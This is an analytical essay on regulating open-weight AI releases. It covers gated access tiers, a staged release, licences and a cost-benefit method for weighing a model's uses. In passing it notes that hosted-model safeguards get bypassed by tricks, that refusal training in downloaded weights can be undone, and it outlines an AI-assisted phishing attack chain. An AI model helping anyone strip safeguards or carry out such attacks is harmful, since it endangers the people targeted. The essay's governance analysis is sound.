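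The objection seems right about any particular model, but researchers could estimate a rough average from past releases. They could take open models released several years ago, list the uses their developers named at the time, look for valuable uses that other people found later, and work out which of these needed the weights. The estimate would give a regulator better evidence than a developer's optimism, but it would still be uncertain, because successful projects attract publicity while failures and private uses go unrecorded, and because a new model may differ from the old ones.

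Wider distribution of power is another benefit that isn't tied to any single use. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights make it easier for new companies to compete and give more people influence over how AI develops. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos showed that a provider can cut off users who depend on it, but nobody could have switched off downloaded copies in the same way. Users who value that security gain from it even in years when nothing goes wrong, as they do from insurance.

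This claim is somewhat easier to test because market concentration can be measured. On OpenRouter, two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model use in late 2024, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, but by late 2025 no single model had more than a quarter. That is evidence of competition among open models on one platform, but it doesn't show whether power over AI as a whole has spread. Some of the influence may pass to cloud companies, because the largest models need expensive computers. Dunivin's figures also suggest that many scientists now depend on a few Chinese developers instead of a few American ones.

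Availability doesn't guarantee use. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that fewer than 10% of people across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America were using AI, although anyone with a suitable computer and an internet connection could already download capable models for free.

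## Limiting who may use a model and for what

A developer can also limit in advance who may use a model and for what, as a prescription does for a drug. This is easiest with a hosted model, but developers of open-weight models have tried to do some of it by releasing a model in stages or attaching conditions to the download.

### One model under two names

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, so the company offers it to all users. When the safeguards flag a request, a less capable model usually answers instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Mythos is for people whose legitimate work the safeguards would block, and they must apply through a cybersecurity or life sciences programme.

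Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for security work:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
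| Specialized | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

This recreates several parts of an indication. The *population* is people who can prove who they are and what they do. An individual needs government photo identification, and a firm that tests other companies' security needs something like a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. This requirement is sensible because a request to break into a server can look the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief.

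Anthropic also limits what the model may be used for. It bans extortion, election interference and several other activities at every level, and approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to customers. In one permitted arrangement, the firm's staff use the model and review the results, and customers never send requests to the model themselves. This is the closest equivalent to a prescription, because customers get the model's help only through a professional. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers send the model their own requests.

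For *monitoring*, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, although its *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that some customers are exempt. Anthropic can narrow or end anyone's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

*Withdrawal* can be much faster for a model than for a drug. Anthropic received the US government's export-control order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). It disabled the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late that evening, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month. Genentech's bevacizumab kept its breast cancer indication for 11 months after the FDA moved to withdraw it. But Genentech got the agency's reasons and a public hearing during those months, whereas Anthropic said the government's letter gave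 no specific details of the security concern.

The arrangement has no real standard of effectiveness. Applicants describe their work, but most don't have to show that Mythos does it better than the tools they already have. Only applicants for the Specialized level must explain what they can't accomplish with Red Team access. Drug regulators similarly reserve some drugs for patients who have already tried the standard treatment. Anthropic publishes test scores, such as 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, but the scores don't measure whether a hospital that uses the model becomes harder to hack.

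These schemes also usually have no outside reviewer. Anthropic writes the rules, judges the applications and earns money from the customers it accepts. It reviews applications together with the US government only for the Specialized level. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme for biologists and also makes the decisions itself. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists an applicant's biosafety controls and intended use among the factors the company considers.

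Such limits can shut out the people a model would help most. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* acknowledged that Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, so most scientists in those fields had to use weaker models while the company set up an access programme. The average loss may be small, since Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on one test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. But that test covers many sciences, and the difference could be far larger for work in virology.

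### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but temporarily held back the weights because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected, according to *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). The model improved most at exploiting flaws, scoring 54.4 on one test, up from 24.4 for the previous version. On a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.

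Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, describe the company releasing the model in three stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI gave wider access to a hosted version, and finally it published the weights.

The vetted stage can show what skilled people can do with a model, and it gives defenders a head start. Z.AI's partners included two universities and several Chinese security companies. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the trials uncovered 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. These figures are evidence of both benefit and risk, since anyone who finds a flaw can repair it or exploit it. But the partners had no reason to misuse the model, so their work couldn't show how often other people would try to.

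Wider hosted access can fill some of that gap. The provider sees what ordinary customers ask for, which tricks get past the safeguards, and how much legitimate work the safeguards block by mistake. It can then correct these problems for everyone at once. Because the provider would know the total number of requests, it could also estimate the rate of attempted misuse if it kept suitable records, as the Quebec researchers estimated the rate of adverse drug events.

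It is unclear how separate these two stages were. The day after the announcement, ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use the model. Three days later, ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) still described a limited release to trusted partners.

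Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, following two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Z.AI can learn the most from this last stage, because people can now modify the model and use it in private, but it can no longer do much with what it learns. According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), the company had protected the hosted version by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the training comes with a downloaded copy, and users can undo it.

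GLM-5.3's size leaves a little control in place. It has 753 billion parameters, and Cornelißen calls the hardware it needs a brutal hurdle, so many people will use it through a hosting company that can still refuse them. But a criminal group with money can rent its own servers, and hardware gets cheaper.

Drug trials also expose more people at each phase, but a drug can fail a phase. Z.AI had said from the start that it would release the weights, so its stages look more like a delay than a test. But it let its announced date pass, so the evaluation apparently had some influence. Two weeks was very little time for the owners of 269 projects to fix their software and for everyone else to install the fixes. Z.AI could have made the process more convincing by announcing in advance which results would lead it to keep the weights private. The Utah acne pilot has such a rule for moving from one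 stage to the next.

### Licences and acceptable-use policies

After publishing a model, the developer can limit its use only through the licence. *Responsible-AI licences* let anyone use, modify and share a model, but they list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares a modified version to include the same list. The research collaboration BigScience released its BLOOM language model in 2022 under such a licence, which forbids, among other things, using the model to give medical advice. Other developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, put the list in a separate *acceptable-use policy* and make the licence conditional on following it.

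The licence for an open-weight model resembles a drug label, but it lists uses that the developer forbids, whereas a label describes a use for which somebody has shown that the drug works. The licence allows any use it doesn't list, whether or not anyone has tested it, and no regulator checks the list. Unlike a label, which doesn't bind the doctor, a licence is meant to bind the user. The label probably has more influence in practice, because it affects what the company may advertise and what doctors and pharmacists know about the drug.

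The limited evidence on compliance is discouraging. Tse and colleagues report that people who upload modified models to sharing platforms don't reliably keep the original restrictions. Someone who downloads a modified version may therefore never learn of the restrictions. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model, although Meta's policy forbade military use. Meta called this use unauthorised.

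Enforcing a licence is difficult because the developer has to discover the breach and then find the person responsible, who may be anonymous or abroad. It is also legally uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights. If it doesn't, a developer would have little legal recourse against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the licence.

A licence can also deter careful users more than harmful ones. Suppose 100 careful clinics and 100 sellers of fake cures want to use a model to give medical advice, which its licence forbids. If 80 of the clinics but only 5 of the sellers obey, the restriction removes 80% of the careful use and 5% of the fraud.

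Licence terms work better against large companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. According to IT之家, the GLM-5.3 licence allows commercial use and modification, and requires a safety review only of organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. Z.AI could plausibly enforce that requirement against a big cloud provider. But the requirement doesn't apply to smaller hosting companies, which someone planning a crime may prefer.

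Tse and colleagues think the platforms that distribute and host models are the main place left to check users' identities and watch for misuse. A platform can delete a modified model that breaks the original terms. Deletion makes the model harder to find but doesn't remove existing copies.

### How much openness a gate gives up

Tse and colleagues argue that gating can keep many of the benefits of openness, in reply to the usual objection that it gives up the reasons for publishing weights. They say a developer has options between hosting a model and publishing it, which include releasing it in stages, giving vetted researchers and auditors deeper access, and letting approved users download the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) also lists structured access and staged release among the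 controls that developers should use as appropriate.

How good this reply is depends on the benefit:

| Benefit of open weights | Vetted access to a hosted model | Download for approved users only |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can test the developer's safety claims | Partly kept | Mostly kept |
| Researchers can study the model's internal workings | Lost, unless the provider gives deeper access | Kept for those approved |
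| A hospital can keep its records in the building | Mostly lost | Kept if the hospital is approved |
| Many companies compete to host the model cheaply | Lost | Mostly lost |
| Users don't depend on the provider | Lost | Mostly kept |
| People nobody thought to invite can discover new uses | Lost | Lost |

Vetted access works well for safety research, where a few hundred qualified people might do most of the useful work, but poorly for price competition and unexpected uses, which depend on giving access to people the developer doesn't know. An amateur who wants to adapt a model to a neglected language may have no accreditation, and a small model developer may not have the staff to review the request.

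Approved downloads preserve the most benefit, but a single leak makes the weights available to anyone. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. With 200, it is about 87%. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. A developer using approved downloads for a dangerous model should probably either keep the group very small or assume that the weights will become public.

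Restricting access temporarily costs less than restricting it permanently, because the benefits of openness are delayed rather than lost. If publishing a model would bring $10 million of extra benefit a month, a two-week delay costs about $5 million and is worth it if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing $100 million of harm. The delay can prevent that harm only if defenders use the two weeks to protect themselves, or if the developer is willing to cancel the release.

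## When judging use by use misleads a release decision

A delay can give defenders time, but the developer still has to decide whether to publish the weights at all. Judging the model's uses one at a time, as a drug regulator would, can mislead the developer in that decision, even though the harm a model can do depends heavily on how people use it.

### The case for judging each use

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, make the best case for judging a model use by use. They work at IBM and write for organisations that want to use a general-purpose model. Developers used to build a separate model for most problems, such as whether to approve a loan, so checking the model also meant checking its use. With a general-purpose model, it no longer does. A model that occasionally writes a false summary poses little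 risk to someone who wants the gist of a film review, but a serious risk to someone about to sign a contract. Invented facts may not matter to a writer who wants ideas for a story.

Piorkowski and colleagues therefore want organisations to examine the model, the use and the context separately. The context includes who types the requests and who reads the results. For example, a company that uses AI to analyse videos of job interviews takes on extra risks if it sends the analysis outside the company. Examining the three separately also saves work, because a company that has tested a model for false statements can reuse the results when it finds another use for the model.

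Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion about the law. They argue that rules for general-purpose models end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Children's stories, legal documents and software raise different concerns, and the models behind them share little except technical properties such as size. Rules about a technology also encourage people to evade them by switching to another. When the European Union restricted crops modified with recombinant DNA, seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky.

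Sometimes a model couldn't recognise a harmful use even in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may look like an ordinary office message about a deadline, and the model has no access to the attachment. A developer would therefore have to stop the model from writing any emails to stop it from writing phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on defences where the harm happens, such as software that scans incoming mail.

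In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng praises a US ban on fake product reviews for regulating the application, since a model can't distinguish a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer who wants a fake one. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, a policy statement from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares AI with a hammer: the law punishes people who attack someone with one but has no special rules for how companies make them.

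### Why separate verdicts don't help a publisher

Ng and Andreessen Horowitz are mainly discussing whom the law should hold responsible. Ng accepts that a developer who releases weights can't control what others do with them, and concludes that regulators should pursue the people who misuse the model. That may well be right about punishment, but a developer who can't stop misuse after release has more reason to consider it beforehand.

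That developer can do little with separate verdicts on each use. If reviewers approve a model for summarising film reviews but reject it for contracts, a law firm can choose not to use it on contracts, but the developer has to publish it for both uses or for neither.

Punishing misuse afterwards also works badly when there are too many cases. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines AI systems that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law regulated only uses, the police would have to pursue every case, while the developer would have little or no duty to prevent the frauds. Punishment helps even less after an irreversible catastrophe.

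Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if rules about uses are impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and the rule does more good than harm. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the place where people use it. With open weights, the decision to publish is the last precaution the developer fully controls.

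### Adding up the uses

A developer making that decision needs to know how much good or harm each use does, because a large benefit can outweigh several small harms:

value of release = sum over uses of (benefit − harm), each relative to no release

The sum includes harmful uses such as fraud. The invented example below has only three uses and measures everything in dollars. It assumes nobody else offers a similar model, so none of these effects would occur without the release.

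| Use | Effect of the release | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 10 million people gain $5 each | +$50 million |
| Fraud | 20,000 cases cost victims $500 each | −$10 million |
| Catastrophic misuse | A 1 in 10,000 chance of $300 billion in damage | −$30 million |
| Total | | +$10 million |

A reviewer who judged each use separately would approve one and reject two, although the release does more good than harm overall. Counting verdicts would also make the result depend on how the reviewer divided up the uses. If the reviewer split ordinary use into translation, programming and tutoring, the count would become three in favour and two against, even though the model had not changed.

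Now suppose existing models already supply 90% of the benefit and half of each harm. The release adds only $5 million of benefit, but it adds $5 million of fraud and $15 million of expected catastrophic damage, so the total falls to −$15 million.

Similar models that already exist may supply more of a release's benefits than of its harms, especially if they are hosted and their providers turn away criminals. Their existence therefore isn't enough to show that the release matters little.

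The result also depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe. The left-hand column of the table below gives that chance if nobody else offers a similar model. In the right-hand column, existing models already account for half of that chance.

| Chance of catastrophe | Total if there are no similar models | Total with existing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +$37 million | −$1.5 million |
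| 1 in 10,000 | +$10 million | −$15 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$260 million | −$150 million |

Without similar models, the total changes sign at a chance of about 1 in 7,500. Wang and colleagues observe that catastrophic harms often have little or no historical data, which makes it nearly impossible to estimate their probability precisely. A reviewer's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

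That uncertainty counts against release. A reviewer who considers all three probabilities equally likely should average the three totals, which gives −$71 million. The middle estimate favours publishing, but the loss if the danger is ten times greater is much larger than the gain if it is ten times smaller.

### Choosing which uses to count

A developer who wants to publish a model will naturally talk about its most appealing use, which makes release look better than it is if a reviewer treats that use as typical. Suppose 10,000 patients at rural clinics gain $500 each. Together they gain $5 million of the $50 million in the example, and the remaining users gain about $4.50 each. A reviewer who assumed that every user gained $500 would value ordinary use at $5 billion, a hundred times too much.

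Focusing on the worst misuse usually has the opposite effect. If there are no similar models and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who considered only the catastrophe would see an expected loss of $30 million and refuse a release worth $10 million.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for rigorous cost-benefit analysis before anyone publishes weights, because publication is irreversible. It also calls it irresponsible to publish models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, which seems to judge a model by one use alone. The two positions are compatible if the danger is large enough. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $300 million, six times the entire benefit, so a reviewer hardly needs to examine the other uses. At 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $30 million, which is less than the benefit, so the other uses can change the answer.

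A focus on the worst misuse can also favour release. If a model passes a test for biological weapons risk, its developer may conclude that the model is safe without considering fraud.

Harms that a reviewer can name also get more attention than benefits that are small and widely spread. A fraud victim may go to the police, but people don't report saving $5. A reviewer who counts the harms and overlooks these benefits will be too reluctant to approve a release.

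But harms can be diffuse too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that because AI could have made any realistic image or video, everybody has to find new ways to judge what is real. If a release caused 50 million people to each spend an extra 20 cents' worth of time checking what they see, the cost would be $10 million. That equals the cost of all the fraud in the example, and it would reduce the total from $10 million to zero.

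### Comparing benefits and harms with the same alternative

A reviewer can include every use and still reach the wrong answer by using one comparator for benefits and another for harms. With the example's figures and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, there are four possible results:

| Comparator for benefits | Comparator for harms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No similar models | No similar models | +$10 million |
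| Existing models | Existing models | −$15 million |
| No similar models | Existing models | +$30 million |
| Existing models | No similar models | −$35 million |

If similar models do exist, the correct total is −$15 million, but developers have an incentive to arrive at +$30 million. They can compare the new model with unaided work in their advertising and with models that criminals could already use in their safety reports. Critics can make the reverse mistake, dismissing the benefits as available elsewhere but blaming the release for all the harm people could do with AI.

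Studies of marginal risk don't prevent this, because they measure only the harm. A developer who argues that criminals already have alternatives should have to consider whether ordinary users have them too.

The decision also depends on what the developer would do instead of publishing the model. Suppose again that nobody else has a similar model, and that hosting it would preserve 80% of the benefit while allowing only 20% of each harm. The hosted model would provide $40 million in benefit, minus $2 million for fraud and $6 million for catastrophic misuse, for a net value of $32 million. Publishing the weights is worth $10 million more than locking the model away, but $22 million less than hosting it. If the model's main users were hospitals that can't send their records elsewhere, publishing might be worth more than hosting.

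### Uses that pass separately and fail together

Like the three uses of the solvent, a model's uses can each be acceptable and still combine into something dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a cyberattack in which AI scans people's social media profiles, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, steals information and hides its tracks. Some of these steps resemble ordinary work, since a salesperson might use the same model to research a customer and write a personal message. A reviewer who assessed research and email separately could reasonably approve both without testing whether the model can carry out the whole attack.

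Wang and colleagues suggest examining such sequences from start to finish. For a biological weapon, the sequence runs from a harmful idea to genetic data, then a live organism, then its release. They ask what makes each stage difficult and whether AI removes the difficulty. A model might do the early reading and planning in one step but leave the attacker just as short of materials and laboratory equipment. This approach is more informative than asking whether each of the model's answers is dangerous by itself.

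Uses can also fail together because they share a flaw. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, an unresolved flaw in one model can cause failures in every application built on it at about the same time, and the publisher can't repair every copy.

Suppose 1,000 online shops run on software written by the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a day-long outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, about ten shops will go down, mostly on different days, and their customers can go elsewhere. If one flaw causes them all, there is a 1% chance that every shop will close on the same day. The average number of outages is ten in both cases, but the second could do far more damage. A reviewer who examined one shop at a time would find a 1% risk in both cases and miss the difference.

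In all these cases, judging each use separately makes publishing look safer than it is. Adding up separate estimates of each harm only partly solves the problem, because the sum leaves out the extra harm that comes from the combination.

### Uses nobody has foreseen

Uses that people discover after release can be good or bad, so leaving them out of the assessment doesn't obviously favour either side. But it does affect the choice between publishing and hosting a model, because a hosting provider can respond when a bad use is discovered.

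Suppose unforeseen uses are equally likely to add or subtract $40 million in value. For published weights, the average effect is zero. A provider that hosts the model could keep it running if those uses are beneficial and withdraw it if they are harmful. If it withdraws the model before much harm occurs, the average effect is a gain of close to $20 million. Ignoring unforeseen uses would therefore make publishing look better, relative to hosting, than it is.

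Hosting has less of an advantage if the best discoveries require people to have the weights, though some of the worst discoveries may require that too. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that people can improve a published model well beyond what its developer saw in the original safety tests.

### When small risks build up

Even a sound comparison can mislead regulators if they repeat it for every release. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of serious misuse by 2% over the level left by the previous one, and a regulator allows any increase below 5%. Every model passes, but after ten releases the risk is about 22% above its original level (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If the regulator had measured from the original level, the third release would have failed, with an increase of about 6%.

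Raman and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't compare an open model only with other available models, because the total risk could then grow exponentially. They call this kind of comparison a "slippery slope". In the 2025 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues describe the danger as a "boiling frog" scenario and recommend comparing marginal risk with a set level of risk that society is willing to tolerate.

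A fixed limit makes sense for a regulator with power over the whole series, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release the tenth model. The previous nine are already public, and withholding the tenth would reduce the risk only from 1.22 to 1.20 times the original level. If the tenth model had large benefits, they might outweigh that reduction.

But every developer can reason this way, which is how the risk builds up. If two companies are ready to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release would add almost no risk, because the other will publish anyway. Somebody would have to stop both to prevent the harm.

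Benefits can also build up, so a regulator who measures the risk of ten releases from a fixed starting point should measure their benefits the same way. In April 2025, Ball thought that the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but that this could change with later models. He considers the decision partly technical and partly political.

If better defences reduced the risk by 2% between releases, they would almost exactly cancel the increase in the example. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, the benefits of stronger defences are spread across society, so no single company or agency has enough reason to pay for them. A regulator shouldn't assume that defences will improve just because everyone would benefit.

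### What a single verdict can hide

Judging the whole model at once also has problems, and the most common may be a weak estimate of benefit. In the original example, if people gain $4 each instead of $5, the total drops from $10 million to zero. Records of what people ask a model wouldn't reveal this error, because they don't show how much the answers helped.

A reviewer would be more likely to notice this after dividing ordinary use into its parts. Perhaps trials support $15 million of the benefit, from tutoring and programming, and the other $35 million is a guess about everything else. Counting only the supported part would reduce the total to −$25 million. That figure would probably be too pessimistic, since the remaining uses are surely worth something, but the reviewer would know that the case for release depended on a guess.

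A total can also hide who is harmed. In the example, 10 million people gain $5 each and 20,000 people lose $500 each to fraud. A positive total doesn't compensate the victims, and a reviewer who gave their losses twice the weight would get a total of zero. Many people would reject the idea that cheaper translation for strangers could make up for some harms, such as fake sexual images of a real person.

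A single verdict is also less useful than separate estimates for each use to people who want to reduce the harm, even though the developer has only one decision to make. Regulators who judge a whole chemical can obscure which use causes the danger, and the same could happen with a model. Email companies need to know if phishing is the main problem, and sellers of synthetic DNA need to know if a model makes their screening more important.

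### One table and one decision

A reviewer could avoid many of these mistakes by estimating each use separately and then making a single decision:

1. List the model's uses, including harmful ones. Add rows for unforeseen uses and for effects that don't belong to any one use, such as security against a provider cutting off access.
2. Choose one comparator for every row. It should be the best realistic alternative to publishing, often hosting the model, and should take account of the models other developers already offer or will soon release.
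3. Estimate the benefit and harm in each row as a range. Record how good the evidence is, who gains and who loses. Include the cost of any defences that the estimates assume.
4. Look for uses that become more harmful in combination, and for flaws that could affect many uses at once.
5. Add up the rows, see which assumptions would reverse the result, and reach one decision about whether to publish.
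6. Check the total risk from this and earlier releases against a limit set in advance.

The method Piorkowski and colleagues recommend fits well into the third step. A reviewer can test the model once for a weakness, such as making false statements, then work out how much that weakness matters in each row.

The procedure can't supply a reliable probability of catastrophe, and that number may outweigh everything else in the table. Reviewers can make the problem a little easier by first calculating how low the probability would have to be to justify publication. In the example without similar models, they then have to decide only whether they are confident that it is below 1 in 7,500, not whether it is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 20,000. If they aren't confident, the other rows can't justify publication.

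The result also depends on who fills in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a developer has little reason to find out how much damage attackers could do with its model, because if it discovered a danger it couldn't prevent, it would have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous model. They would rather have outsiders lead these tests, but warn that outsiders can have biases too. They note that a few organisations had funded much of the research on AI and biological weapons until shortly before they wrote.

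A regulator with lasting oversight of the developer might get more honest answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI companies, chosen for instance by their annual research spending, instead of particular models or uses. Technical thresholds for models go out of date quickly, and a company's procedures and activities can reveal risks that a test of one model would miss. Such oversight would help a regulator decide which developers' tables to inspect and how far to trust them, but each set of weights would still need its own decision.

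Even honest reviewers may find that the plausible totals range from clearly positive to clearly negative. Waiting for better evidence can then be worthwhile. Suppose again that the three probabilities of catastrophe are equally likely, and that a year of research would reveal which is correct. The developer would publish in the two favourable cases, gaining $10 million or $37 million, and hold back in the third. Waiting would therefore be worth about $16 million on average, before subtracting the cost of the research and the year's lost benefits, while publishing immediately would be worth −$71 million. Real research would rarely be this conclusive, so the true value of waiting would be lower.
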